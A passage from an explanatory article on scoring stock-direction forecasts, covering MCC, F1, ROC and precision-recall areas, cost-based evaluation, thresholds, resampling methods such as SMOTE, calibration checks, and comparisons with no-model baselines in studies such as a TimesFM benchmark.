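This correlation runs from −1, when every forecast is wrong, to +1, when every forecast is right. Its value is the same whichever class counts as positive.

The MCC measures how far a model's true positives exceed the number expected by chance, relative to how often the market rises and how often the model predicts a rise. If Model A's forecasts were unrelated to the outcomes, it would average 0.513 × 530 = 272 true positives. It has 297, about 25 more, which is 0.025 of all days. Dividing by √(b(1 − b)q(1 − q)), which is 0.249, gives an MCC of 0.10. This is a weak association, as expected for a model that is right on 55% of days.

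For the always-up rule the formula gives 0/0. There is no association to measure when the forecast never varies, and most software reports zero.

### Areas under curves

Accuracy, F1 and MCC all need a decision threshold. Another family of scores uses the model's probabilities directly and covers every threshold at once.

A ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots recall against the share of falls wrongly forecast as "up" as the threshold is lowered. The area under the curve equals the chance that a randomly chosen rise has a higher forecast probability of "up" than a randomly chosen fall, with ties counting half. The first section's 20 days, with 12 rises and 8 falls, make 96 such pairs. The rise has the higher probability in 65 pairs and ties in two, so the area is 66/96, or 0.69. Uninformative probabilities give an area of 0.5 on average.

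A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall over the same range of thresholds. A common summary of the area under it is average precision, which sums the precision at each threshold, weighted by the gain in recall from the previous threshold. Average precision for the 20 days is 0.78. An uninformative ranking would score about the base rate of 0.60, or slightly more in small samples.

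The choice between ROC area and average precision depends on how rare the positive class is. Baygin and colleagues started with 100 positives and 100 negatives, then repeated each negative 99 times so that positives made up 1% of the data. The ROC area stayed at 0.866, but average precision fell from 0.884 to 0.354. A trader acting on a model's few strongest signals for a rare event would learn more from average precision, since most of those signals could be false even with a good ROC area.

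A model can have a good ROC area even when its forecasts are useless. Suppose a model gives every day a probability of a rise between 0.51 and 0.60, and tends to put the days when the stock does rise near the top of that range. Its ROC area may be well above 0.5, but with a threshold of 0.5 it forecasts "up" every day. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) therefore recommends scoring the final decisions, threshold included, whenever the user receives decisions.

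Both areas use only the order of the probabilities, so neither depends on whether the probabilities are realistic. Baygin and colleagues took one set of 5,000 predictions and made versions that were too cautious, about right and too confident. All three had a ROC area of 0.825 and an accuracy of 76.9%. Someone who sizes bets by probability would lose by using the overconfident version, and would need a calibration test to detect the overconfidence.

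Average precision also leaves out true negatives, as F1 does, and its value can depend on how the area is computed. When Baygin and colleagues rounded the scores in their 1% dataset to seven distinct values, the step-by-step method gave 0.230 and joining the points with straight lines gave 0.412.

### The case for MCC over F1, and the objections

Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, argue that researchers in every field should prefer MCC to accuracy and F1, mainly because MCC is high only if a classifier does well on both classes. They illustrate this with six invented confusion matrices. In one, 91 of 100 patients are sick, and the classifier labels 90 of the sick patients and all 9 healthy ones as sick. Accuracy is 0.90, F1 is 0.95 and MCC is −0.03.

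More relevant to stocks is their example with 50 positives and 50 negatives, because most people would assume that balanced classes are safe. The classifier calls nearly everything positive, and gets 47 of the positives right but only 5 of the negatives. F1 is 0.66, which sounds respectable. MCC is 0.07. (The always-up rule would get an F1 of 0.67 on the same data.)

Chicco and Jurman also computed F1 and MCC for all 21 million possible confusion matrices with 500 cases. For a given F1, MCC can range from roughly F1 − 1 to F1, so an F1 of 0.69 can go with an MCC anywhere from about −0.31 to 0.69. Much of this spread arises because F1 ignores true negatives. When Baygin and colleagues held the other three cells fixed and increased the true negatives from 0 to 10,000, F1 stayed at 0.900 while MCC rose from −0.10 to 0.90. *Assessing Software Defection Prediction Performance* (2020) shows a related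 problem in research on finding faults in code. Two classifiers both have an F1 of 0.5, but one has an MCC of 0.44 and the other has an MCC of zero, which is no better than chance.

In a test on gene data from 62 people, 40 of whom had colon cancer, the top-ranked method depended on the score used. K-nearest neighbours had the highest F1 (0.87), while gradient boosting had the highest Matthews correlation coefficient (0.55). K-nearest neighbours correctly identified 92% of the patients but only 52% of the healthy people. Gradient boosting correctly identified 85% of the patients and 69% of the healthy people.

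Some of this advice appears in *ESR Essentials*, a guide to performance measures for medical imaging, which describes MCC as more informative than accuracy or F1. In a later paper, Chicco and Jurman (2023) argue that MCC should also replace the area under the ROC curve.

One objection to MCC is that, like F1, it changes with the base rate even if the model's hit rates stay the same. *Mind your prevalence!* gives an example in which a model's hit rate rises from 68% to 71% on positives and from 85% to 89% on negatives, but MCC falls from 0.520 to 0.377 because the share of positives in the data rises from 60% to 90%.

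MCC's dependence on the base rate is a small problem for daily forecasts. The S&P 500 rose on 59.7% of days in 2019 and on 43.0% in 2022. If Model A correctly predicted the same shares of rises and falls in both years, its MCC would be 0.10 each time, but its F1 would drop from 0.60 in 2019 to 0.52 in 2022. A reader who relied on F1 would think the model had got worse. At a ten-year horizon, with a base rate of 90%, the same shares would give an MCC of only 0.06, so comparing MCC across very different horizons is a mistake.

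Foody (2023) points out in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* that all these scores assume correct labels. Foody's simulations show that label errors can give a classifier no better than a coin toss a fairly high MCC. Stock labels come from recorded prices, so they contain fewer errors than medical diagnoses, but still some. If Monday's recorded close is too high, Monday's return will be too high and Tuesday's too low, and a model that always predicts reversals will seem to have predicted Tuesday's fall. This is a bigger risk for small, rarely traded stocks than for an index.

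Ferrer objects that MCC favours lopsided forecasts. Suppose 1,000 days divide equally into rises and falls, and two models each make 450 errors, so both are right 55% of the time. One spreads its errors evenly between rises and falls and has an MCC of 0.10. The other predicts a rise on 950 days and a fall on 50, getting all 500 rises but only 50 of the falls right, and has an MCC of 0.23. Ferrer sees no reason to prefer the second model, since predicting one direction more or less often is neither good nor bad in itself.

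The arithmetic is right, but the criticism seems too harsh for this use. The lopsided model made 50 "down" forecasts and all were correct, which is far less likely to happen by luck than a slight edge over 1,000 days. MCC measures whether forecasts and outcomes are related, so it should be higher for this model. Ferrer's point is stronger for choosing which model to use, because that choice depends on the damage each error does.

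### Letting the costs of errors decide

Ferrer proposes assigning a cost to each kind of error and computing the average cost. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* recommends the same approach and advises against both Fβ and MCC. *Selecting a classification performance measure* (Hand, Christen and Ziyad, 2024) likewise holds that the measure should match the problem.

For a direction forecast, the two costs are that of a false "up" (buying before a fall) and that of a missed rise. Taking a missed rise as the unit and writing r for the cost of a false "up", the totals over the 1,000 days are

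Model A: 216r + 233

Always "up": 470r

Always "down": 530

If the two errors cost the same, Model A has the lowest total, at 449, against 470 for the always-up rule and 530 for never buying. If a false "up" costs twice as much as a missed rise, Model A's total is 665, and the investor would do better never to buy, which still totals 530. If it costs half as much, Model A's total is 341 and the always-up rule's is 235, so the investor would do better to buy and hold. Model A has the lowest total only when r, the cost of a false "up" divided by that of a missed rise, is between about 0.92 and 1.38. This range is narrow, even though Model A scores better than both constant forecasts on accuracy, balanced accuracy and MCC. Moving the model's threshold to suit the costs could widen it.

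Ferrer divides the model's total cost by that of the constant forecast with the lower total. If the result is above 1, the user should drop the model or at least change its threshold. When both kinds of error have equal costs, Model A gets 449/470, or 0.96.

People who use the familiar scores make assumptions about the cost of each error without noticing. Accuracy treats both errors as equally costly. Balanced accuracy gives an error a higher cost when the true class is rarer, so r is 530/470, or 1.13, for these 1,000 days. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) extends the idea to the ROC area, interpreting it as an average over a range of possible costs.

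Choosing the costs is difficult because they differ between users. A pension fund that must stay invested and a trader who can sit in cash would not agree on r. Fixed costs also wrongly treat all falls as equally expensive. A researcher who doesn't know who will use a forecast can publish the four counts of the confusion matrix instead of guessing the costs. Readers can then compute the cost and every score in this section except the curve areas.

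### Which score answers which question

In the table, b is the share of cases in the positive class and q is the share of positive forecasts.

| Question | Score | Typical value with no information | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often is the direction right? | Accuracy | b for always "up" | Which kind of error the model makes |
| How reliable is an "up" forecast? | Precision | b | Missed rises |
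| How many of the rises does the model catch? | Recall | q | False "up" forecasts |
| Can the model find a rare class? | F1 for that class | Up to 2b/(1 + b) | True negatives |
| Does it recognise both rises and falls? | Balanced accuracy | 50% | How common each class is |
| Are forecasts and outcomes related? | MCC | 0 | The costs of errors |
| Do rises get higher probabilities than falls? | ROC area | 0.5 | Threshold, calibration, base rate |
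| Are the strongest signals for a rare class right? | Precision-recall area | About b | True negatives, calibration |
| Which forecast does least damage? | Expected cost | Cost of the cheaper constant forecast | Differences in size between moves |

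## Choosing a threshold and correcting for uneven classes

A forecaster unhappy with a model's scores can move the decision threshold or retrain the model to give the rarer class more weight. Both change how often the model forecasts that class, but retraining this way usually also distorts the predicted probabilities.

### Where each score puts the threshold

Suppose the probabilities are calibrated, so that events given a 60% chance happen about 60% of the time. A threshold of 0.5 then gives the highest expected accuracy, because each day gets its more likely label. Balanced accuracy is highest when the threshold equals the base rate. The best threshold for F1 depends on the model. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) proved in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* that it is half the highest F1 the model can reach.

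F1 is twice the number of correct "up" forecasts, divided by the sum of actual rises and "up" forecasts. Switching a day from "down" to "up" adds 1 to the denominator and an expected 2p to the numerator, where p is the probability of a rise that day. This improves the ratio only if 2p is above the current F1, so F1 is highest when days are switched in descending order of p until p falls to F1/2. Since F1 can't exceed 1, this threshold can't exceed 0.5.

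Suppose a model's daily probabilities of a rise all lie between 0.48 and 0.58 and average 0.53. Forecasting "up" every day gives the F1 of 0.69 found earlier for this base rate, and the threshold that maximizes F1 is half of that, about 0.35. Every day's probability is above this threshold, so tuning for F1 turns the model into the always-up rule and discards whatever it had learned about which days are more likely to bring a rise. To forecast "down" on any day, the model would have to put the chance of a rise below 0.35, which is a very extreme forecast for a share index.

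| Score to maximise | Best threshold | Probabilities of 0.48 to 0.58, base rate 53% | Rare "buy" label, base rate 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.5 | "Down" only below 0.50 | Few or no "buy" forecasts |
| Balanced accuracy | Base rate | "Up" above 0.53 | "Buy" above 0.05 |
| F1 | Half the best F1 | "Up" every day | "Buy" above 0.15, if the best F1 is 0.30 |

A threshold tuned to F1 is often reasonable for the rare label, because a threshold of 0.5 would give almost no "buy" forecasts. It still goes wrong if the model has no predictive power. Lipton and colleagues built a system to tag biomedical articles with 26,853 subject terms, and set a separate threshold for each term to maximise macro F1. The model could not predict some rare terms, including "Platypus", so their thresholds dropped almost to zero and the system attached those terms to more than a third of the test articles. A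 fund that tuned a threshold for each of 500 shares in this way could end up always forecasting "up" for every share its model can't predict.

Thresholds tuned on small samples also tend to do worse on new data. On the 20 days of the first section, F1 peaks at 0.79 with a threshold just below 0.48, compared with 0.72 at 0.5, but some of that gain is luck. Lipton and colleagues call this a winner's curse. They calculate that when 5% of days are positive and fewer than about 380 days are available for tuning, an uninformative model has a 5% chance of getting its best F1 from an absurd threshold that labels only the top-scoring day positive. The forecaster should therefore choose the threshold on validation days and score it on later ones. An investor who knows the gains, losses and costs of acting on a forecast can derive a threshold from those instead.

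### Class weights, resampling, SMOTE and focal loss

Suppose 50 of 1,000 training days are "buy" days. A well-calibrated model will rarely give "buy" a probability above 0.5, so it will hardly ever forecast "buy" at the default threshold. Lowering the threshold fixes that, but it doesn't help if 50 examples are too few to learn from.

Class weights multiply each day's loss, which the model minimises in training, by a number that depends on the day's class. The usual loss for one day is −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the label that occurred. With balanced weights, each "buy" day here counts 19 times as much as any other day, so the two classes carry equal total weight. Weighting makes the model forecast "buy" more often, much as a lower threshold would, without discarding any data.

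Undersampling deletes non-"buy" days at random until only 50 remain. This speeds up training, which matters with millions of half-second price records, but in this example it discards 900 of the 1,000 days. Random oversampling repeats "buy" days until there are 950 of them. This has much the same effect as class weights, though a flexible model may memorise the repeated days.

SMOTE (Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique) tries to relieve the shortage of examples by inventing new ones. For a "buy" day with inputs x, it finds the nearest other "buy" days, normally five, picks one of them at random (x′), and creates

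new example = x + λ(x′ − x), with λ drawn at random between 0 and 1

If x has a previous-day return of −1.0% and trading volume at 1.5 times normal, x′ has −2.0% and 1.9 times, and λ is 0.25, the synthetic "buy" day has −1.25% and 1.6 times. Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026), in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, counted more than 34,000 works that cite the method. Its weakness for market data is that x might come from 2008 and x′ from 2020, and nothing guarantees that a day halfway between them would also have been followed by a large gain. (Resampling before splitting the data is worse still, because blends of test days then enter the training set.)

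Focal loss multiplies each day's loss by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct label and γ is often 2. A day with p = 0.95 then counts for 0.0025 of its normal loss, while a missed "buy" day with p = 0.05 counts for 0.90. This helps when huge numbers of easy cases dominate a neural network's training, but direction forecasting has few easy cases. If p always lies between 0.42 and 0.58, the multiplier ranges only from 0.34 to 0.18. Focal loss also distorts probabilities. With γ = 2 and a true probability of 5%, the model minimises its expected loss by outputting about 25%.

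A 53/47 split between rises and falls rarely needs correction. Balanced class weights would differ by a factor of only 1.13, which has about the same effect as raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.53, and the model has 470 falls to learn from in every 1,000 days. If it still forecasts "up" every day, its inputs probably contain little information about direction, and rebalancing can't change that. With a 5/95 split, the default threshold fails and examples of the rarer class are scarce, so a correction may be worth trying.

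Results on non-financial data fit this contrast. Medlin, Leyffer and Raghavan (2025), in *Sampling Imbalanced Data with Multi-objective Bilevel Optimization*, trained the same neural network with and without resampling and reported F1 averaged over the two classes. On a spam dataset with 39% of cases in the smaller class, F1 was 0.92 without resampling and 0.91 to 0.93 with six resampling methods. On a biological dataset with 6% of cases in the smaller class, resampling raised F1 from 0.49 to between 0.65 and 0.92. This second result is weaker than it looks, because a model that never forecasts the rare class would also score 0.49, the comparison did not test a lower threshold, and a test set of one-fifth of the 335 cases contains only about four rare ones.

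### How balancing changes the probabilities

A model trained on equal classes learns that the rare class is common, and its probabilities for that class are too high. The correction uses odds, the probability of an event divided by the probability that it doesn't happen:

true odds = output odds × (odds of the class in the real data / odds of the class in the training data)

After training on equal classes, the last denominator is 1. If the true share is 5%, an output of 0.70 has odds of 0.70/0.30 = 2.33, and the corrected odds are 2.33 × 0.05/0.95 = 0.123. These odds correspond to a probability of 0.123/1.123, or about 0.11. A forecast that looked like a strong "buy" therefore has only about an 11% chance of being right, although that is still about twice the base rate.

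| Output after training on equal classes | Probability if the true share is 5% | Probability if the true share is 53% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.33 |
| 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.53 |
| 0.70 | 0.11 | 0.72 |
| 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.91 |
| 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.96 |

The formula is old. *Learning When Training Data are Costly* (2011) applies an adjustment of this kind to decision trees and credits Elkan with formally deriving an equivalent method. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001), Elkan also argues that rebalancing the training data has little effect on the classifiers that standard Bayesian and decision-tree methods produce.

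In the table's second row, a cut-off of 0.50 on the balanced model's output is the same as a cut-off of 0.05 on the true probability, which is why balancing resembles moving the threshold. *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (2026) likewise notes that, with two classes, adjusting a model's log-odds for class shares is equivalent to moving the threshold.

The correction is exact only if balancing changed the class shares but not the mix of cases within each class. Undersampling meets that condition on average, but SMOTE does not, because it adds cases that never occurred. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, tested the formula on gradient-boosted trees trained with SMOTE. The average gap between predicted and observed frequencies, known as the expected calibration error, rose from 0.090 before the correction to 0.096 after it.

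Correcting for uneven classes is harder in markets because the true share of each class changes. In the earlier example, the share of days with gains above 1% was about 5% in a calm market and 31% in a turbulent one. The same output of 0.70 would then correspond to a probability of 0.11 in the calm market and 0.51 in the turbulent one, unless the model's inputs already capture the change in volatility.

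### Tests of resampling outside finance

Some of the best evidence comes from medicine, where doctors act on the probabilities themselves. In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (2022), van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues used data on 3,369 women, 20% of whom had a malignancy, to predict whether ovarian tumours were malignant. They fitted logistic regressions to the original training data and to versions balanced by undersampling, oversampling and SMOTE, then tested every model on 674 women with the natural class proportions.

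The average area under the ROC curve was 0.79 to 0.80 for every method. At a threshold of 0.5, the uncorrected models caught about 30% of the malignant tumours and correctly classified 96% of the benign ones. Balancing the training data changed these figures to roughly 70% and 75%. Lowering the threshold to 0.192, the share of malignant tumours in the training set, gave roughly the same figures without any balancing.

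Balancing also made the predicted risks far too high. The calibration intercept, the constant that must be added to a model's log-odds to correct its average prediction, should be close to zero. It was about 0.05 for the uncorrected models and between −1.32 and −1.50 for the balanced ones. The odds formula gives ln(0.192/0.808), or −1.44. In simulations with true shares of 30%, 10% and 1%, the median intercepts after balancing were at most −0.7, −2.1 and −4.5, close to the formula's −0.85, −2.20 and −4.60. For a 53% share, the formula gives +0.12, so balancing an ordinary up-or-down label does little harm or good.

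*Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to ten clinical datasets with 605,842 patients and to several kinds of machine-learning model. No resampling method systematically improved the ROC area, and all of them worsened the Brier score, with median increases of 0.029 to 0.080. The one clear gain in ROC area came from undersampling with a random forest that predicted low blood sugar in intensive care. Its ROC area rose from 0.88 to 0.91, but its Brier score worsened from 0.016 to 0.118.

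Some corrections damage calibration much more than others. Across Liu's five datasets and two types of tree model, the expected calibration error averaged 0.052 without correction, 0.058 with class weights, 0.061 with SMOTE and 0.186 with undersampling. But F1 improved from 0.530 without correction to 0.546 with SMOTE and 0.555 with undersampling, so a researcher who looked only at F1 would have picked undersampling, the method with the worst calibration.

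Some evidence does favour resampling. Kovács tested 85 oversampling methods on 104 datasets in 2019, and Intharah and colleagues report that SMOTE raised the average ROC area from 0.812 to 0.881 for decision trees and from 0.857 to 0.900 for support vector machines. But Kovács's comparison included no strong tree ensembles, class weights or tuned thresholds. When Intharah and colleagues tested random forests and gradient boosting themselves, SMOTE made no significant difference to the ROC area. They also found that a tuned threshold without resampling gave a G-mean (the square root of the product of the two classes' hit rates) about 0.04 higher than SMOTE did. Resampling therefore seems to help weak models more than strong ones.

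Most published studies of new resampling methods don't show whether the methods work better than moving the decision threshold. Of 71 empirical studies that Intharah and colleagues audited, three made that comparison and none reported calibration.

### Two studies of Chinese futures

Fewer tests use financial data, but two from 2025 report gains from correcting imbalance. Peng, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Prediction of high-frequency futures return directions*, studied 15 heavily traded Chinese futures over 18 trading days in October 2024. They used models to predict the average return over the next five seconds from 25 seconds of trades and orders. They labelled the top 5% of returns "up", trained on two days, tested on the third and then moved the window forward a day.

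They give detailed scores for gold, tin, zinc and rebar. The table shows the logistic regressions' scores averaged across those four, and its last row shows the scores from always forecasting "up" at a 5% base rate.

| Method | Recall | Balanced accuracy | F-measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | Under 0.01 | 0.50 | Under 0.01 |
| Undersampling | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| SMOTE | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
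| "Mean-uncertainty" method | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| Always "up" | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.34 |

Instead of F1, Peng and colleagues use an F-measure with β set to the logarithm of the class ratio, about 2.9, so a missed rise counts almost nine times as much as a false alarm. On this measure, a constant "up" forecast scores 0.34, better than SMOTE and only just below the winning method. Balanced accuracy is more informative, and at 0.61 it suggests some skill. Most "up" forecasts were still false alarms. For gold, the winning method's scores imply that about 6% of its "up" forecasts were right, against a base rate of 5%.

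The mean-uncertainty method is based on an elaborate theory of uncertain distributions, but in practice it fits an ordinary logistic regression, adds a constant to the log-odds and applies a threshold of 0.5, which is equivalent to lowering the threshold. The study didn't compare the method with a simply tuned threshold, so it can't show that the theory adds anything. It does show that a shifted threshold did better than SMOTE and undersampling on all three averages. The logistic version also earned more per trade than the other logistic regressions on 80% of the products, but the average gains on "up" forecasts ranged from about 0.0001% to 0.012% before trading costs.

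*Label Unbalance in High-frequency Trading* tested three kinds of neural network on six futures over 20 trading days in May 2023, with the last tenth of the data as the test set. There were about eight flat cases for every rise and about eight for every fall. Weighted losses worked best, with weights for up, flat and down of either 8, 1 and 8 or milder values that work out to 0.45, 0.10 and 0.45. Focal loss and resampling were sometimes worse than no correction.

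Two details of the design weaken these findings. The paper describes undersampling as dropping one-eighth of the flat cases in each pass through the data, which would still leave seven flat cases for every rise, so this hardly tested balanced classes. Training also stopped when accuracy stopped improving, although a model that always forecasts "flat" scores well on accuracy with such labels. The test period was only about two days and the results appear only as charts, so the study is at most a reason to try class weights before resampling.

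### Checking calibration

A reliability table groups test days by predicted probability and compares the average prediction in each group with the share of days on which the price rose. The example below uses 1,000 invented days.

| Predicted probability | Days | Average prediction | Rises | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.50 | 160 | 0.49 | 78 | 48.8% |
| 0.50 to 0.52 | 240 | 0.51 | 125 | 52.1% |
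| 0.52 to 0.54 | 260 | 0.53 | 134 | 51.5% |
| 0.54 to 0.56 | 200 | 0.55 | 112 | 56.0% |
| 0.56 and above | 140 | 0.57 | 81 | 57.9% |

The predictions are close to the observed shares in every group. Weighting each group's gap by its number of days gives an expected calibration error of 0.010. But the observed share in a group of 200 days has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so even 1,000 days are too few to rule out a modest miscalibration. Using wider groups or pooling several years reduces the standard error.

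The Brier score, the average squared gap between probability and outcome, is 0.2483 for this model if each day is given its group's average prediction. A constant forecast of 0.53 would score 0.53 × 0.47 = 0.2491. The model is better by 0.0008, which is a normal gap for daily direction forecasts, so a Brier score means little without the constant forecast's score for comparison. The score also combines calibration with the ability to tell rises from falls, so a forecaster needs the reliability table to see which of the two is causing a poor score.

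Both checks need test data with the natural class shares. Suppose a label applies to 5% of days and two useless models forecast it. One gives every day a probability of 0.05, and the other, trained on equal classes, gives every day 0.50. On natural data their Brier scores are 0.0475 and 0.25, so the first is clearly better. On test data balanced to 50/50, the scores are 0.4525 and 0.25, and the order reverses. A reliability table built on balanced data is also misleading, because outputs of 0.70 that come true about 70% of the time in the test would come true about 11% of the time in the market. Ferrer states the general rule that the class shares implicit in a model's probabilities must match those of the data it will be used on.

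Scoring the rare class separately is misleading for a similar reason. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues criticise an earlier study for concluding from a lower Brier score in the rare class that undersampling improved the probabilities. Any model that raises all its predicted probabilities for that class will lower that score.

If the check fails, the forecaster can recalibrate by fitting a curve from the model's outputs to actual outcomes on held-out days, again keeping the natural class shares. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve, and isotonic regression fits steps that never go down. In Liu's tests, Platt scaling cut the expected calibration error after SMOTE from 0.061 to 0.021, and isotonic regression cut it to 0.025. The S-shape doesn't suit every model, and Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford warn against applying Platt scaling automatically in *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after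 undersampling* (2024). They find that it may be appropriate after undersampling if it would also have calibrated the same model trained on all the data.

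## Comparing the score with rules that need no model

Good calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. If prices rise on 53% of days, a forecaster who gives every day a 0.53 probability of a rise is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which days are more likely to have one. To find out whether a model adds anything, its user has to compare its forecasts with ones that need no model.

### Four simple rules

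Each rule takes a few lines of code, and the forecaster should run it on the same test periods and with the same labels as the model.

The first is the familiar always-up rule, which scores the base rate of the test data.

The majority-class rule always forecasts the class that was more common in the training data. For a share index, that class is usually "up", so the rule matches the always-up rule. For a rare label, such as a daily gain of at least 1%, the majority class is "no". A majority-class rule trained on 2021 would have forecast "up" throughout 2022, when the S&P 500 rose on only 43.0% of days. A researcher who took the majority class from 2022 itself would forecast "down" and be right on about 57% of days, but nobody could have known in January 2022 which class would be more common that year.

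The third rule, called persistence, repeats yesterday's direction or, for longer horizons, that of the last completed period. If each period's direction is independent of the last, the rule is right whenever two rises or two falls occur in a row, which has a probability of b² + (1 − b)² for a base rate of b. In a rising market it therefore normally scores lower than the always-up rule. If it scores higher, prices have been moving in streaks, and a complicated model with a similar score may have learned only to follow them. *Forecasting Intraday USD/CAD Exchange Rate with News-Derived Monetary-Policy Signals* (2026) uses both the majority-class and persistence rules to separate a real signal from class imbalance and simple persistence.

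The table gives the expected accuracy of three forecasts that contain no information about the period ahead.

| Base rate | Always "up" | "Up" on a random 80% of periods | Last period's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43% | 43% | 46% | 51% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 53% | 53% | 52% | 50% |
| 70% | 70% | 62% | 58% |
| 90% | 90% | 74% | 82% |

The fourth rule, for models that forecast a price level, is to predict that the next price will equal the current one. This prediction gives no direction, so it can only serve as a reference for the size of a model's errors. To get a direction from a price-level model, the forecaster compares its forecast with the current price. If an index is now at 6,000, a forecast of 5,985 means "down".

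### Excess accuracy

Excess accuracy is a model's directional accuracy minus that of the always-up rule on the same periods. For Model A from the earlier example, it is 55.1% − 53.0%, or 2.1 percentage points. Compared with a coin toss at 50%, the model would seem to have an edge of 5.1 points, but three of those points come from the market having risen in 53.0% of the periods.

The error grows with the base rate, which is higher at longer horizons. At a base rate of 70%, the random forecast in the table above would appear to have a 12-point edge if it were compared with 50%.

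The model and the always-up rule agree whenever the model forecasts "up", so only the "down" forecasts can separate them. Each correct one puts the model ahead by one and each wrong one puts it behind by one:

excess accuracy = (TN − FN) / number of forecasts

For Model A this is (254 − 233)/1,000, or 2.1% again. Excess accuracy is therefore positive only if more than half of the "down" forecasts are right. Random "down" forecasts are right 47% of the time at a base rate of 53%, so a model needs only a little skill to get above half, but at a base rate of 70% they are right only 30% of the time and it needs much more.

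A negative excess accuracy doesn't prove that a model has no skill. Suppose a model correctly predicts 60% of rises and 60% of falls in a market with a base rate of 70%. Its excess accuracy is −10 points, yet its MCC is 0.18, a stronger association than Model A's 0.10. At its current threshold it is less accurate than the always-up rule, but a different threshold might help. In a falling market, a forecast with no skill can have a positive excess accuracy. A constant "down" forecast would have had an excess accuracy of about 14 points in 2022. Reporting balanced accuracy or MCC next to excess accuracy guards against both mistakes.

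### The TimesFM benchmark

TimesFM is a Google neural network pretrained on many kinds of time series so that it can forecast new ones. *When Directional Accuracy Lies* (Cheung, 2026) adapted it to US shares with LoRA, a technique that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. An early version seemed to get the direction right about 80% of the time, while later versions for single industry sectors dropped towards 50%. Cheung considered the 80% figure the suspicious one.

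The original score of 0.778 came from only about 45 test windows, or 35 correct forecasts. To recreate the conditions, Cheung trained a model on the rising market of 2014 to 2023 and tested it on 2024 to 2026, using shares that were not in the training data. At a horizon of 128 trading days, about six months, the model scored 0.626 and the always-up rule scored 0.704. At 8, 32 and 64 days, the model scored 10 to 13 points below the rule.

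Cheung concludes that the 80% came from the market's trend. That is very likely, but the recreation did not reproduce the 0.778, and Cheung gives no base rate for the original 45 windows. With so few windows, luck could account for part of the gap between 0.704 and 0.778.

The main benchmark covers companies in the NASDAQ-100 and the S&P 500 over three test periods between 2020 and 2026. The table shows excess accuracy, in percentage points, on shares kept out of training, averaged over the three periods. "Original" is TimesFM without financial training.

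| Trading days ahead | NASDAQ-100, adapted | NASDAQ-100, original | S&P 500, adapted | S&P 500, one model per sector | S&P 500, original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +3.6 | −4.7 | +0.4 | −3.1 | −2.4 |
| 4 | +6.1 | −0.7 | −0.9 | −3.6 | −2.2 |
| 8 | −2.4 | −5.3 | +0.2 | −3.9 | −7.4 |
| 16 | +0.6 | −1.7 | +1.9 | +0.1 | −2.8 |
| 32 | +0.1 | −6.2 | −0.5 | −4.5 | −8.0 |
| 64 | 0.0 | −1.1 | −1.7 | −4.4 | −5.9 |
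| 128 | −8.1 | −15.1 | −1.7 | −5.9 | −12.5 |

The adapted model's results scatter around zero, and Cheung's uncertainty intervals for them include zero at every horizon. The largest gain was 6.1 points, at four days on the NASDAQ-100, but the model had a small loss at that horizon on the S&P 500. At 128 days it was right 63.0% of the time on the NASDAQ-100 and 64.1% on the S&P 500, above 50% but below the base rates of 71.0% and 65.8%.

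Financial training did reduce price errors. On S&P 500 shares, the average absolute error fell from 16.31 to 15.15, slightly below the 15.56 of a simple forecast that prices always rise. On the NASDAQ-100, it fell from 26.44 to 25.15, still above the simple forecast's 24.91. Cheung treats the two results together as a tie with the simple forecast.

The benchmark includes only companies that are in the two indexes now, so firms that collapsed or dropped out are missing. This raises the base rate and probably makes the always-up rule harder to beat than it would have been for a real investor. Cheung also trained each model with a single random seed, and another seed could change the results.

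Long windows are also scarce. Over the three test periods, the model's forecasts differed from the always-up rule on only 30 of the 128-day windows for the S&P 500 and 23 for the NASDAQ-100. They can differ only when the model predicts "down", so the whole long-horizon comparison depends on those 53 forecasts, and Cheung claims no statistical significance for it. Cheung acknowledges that the choice of windows under-samples short horizons too. A few good weeks for the whole market may therefore explain the 68.4% base rate at 8 days in the recreated test, which is far higher than one would expect for single shares over so short a period.

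### An accuracy of 97.6%

*A Hybrid LSTM–XGBoost Framework for Multi-Horizon Stock Return Prediction* (Mostafa, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher score. The study covers 14 large US companies, with data from 2010 onwards and a test period ending in June 2016. An LSTM, a neural network for sequences, condenses the last 60 days into 64 numbers. XGBoost, an ensemble of decision trees, predicts the return from these numbers and 14 technical indicators. The paper also gives the always-up rule's score at each horizon.

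| Trading days ahead | Hybrid model | Always "up" | Excess accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 57.0% | 59.9% | −2.9 |
| 90 | 64.4% | 72.4% | −8.0 |
| 252 | 84.9% | 91.2% | −6.3 |
| 365 | 97.6% | 97.8% | −0.2 |

The model does worse than the no-model rule at every horizon. Its accuracy climbs by 40 points from the first row to the last because rises become more common. The abstract recommends the "above-base-rate gap at short horizons" as the more informative signal, but the table contains no such gap.

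For 12 of the 14 companies, the 30-day accuracies of the LSTM alone and XGBoost alone add up to exactly 100%. The simplest explanation is that the LSTM forecast "down" every time and XGBoost forecast "up" every time. The LSTM's overall accuracy of 40.1% fits this, because it is exactly what an always-down rule scores when the base rate is 59.9%. Mostafa and colleagues describe 40.1% as worse than chance and contrast it with XGBoost's 59.2%, but most of that difference may come from comparing one constant forecast with another.

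### Neural networks that forecast prices

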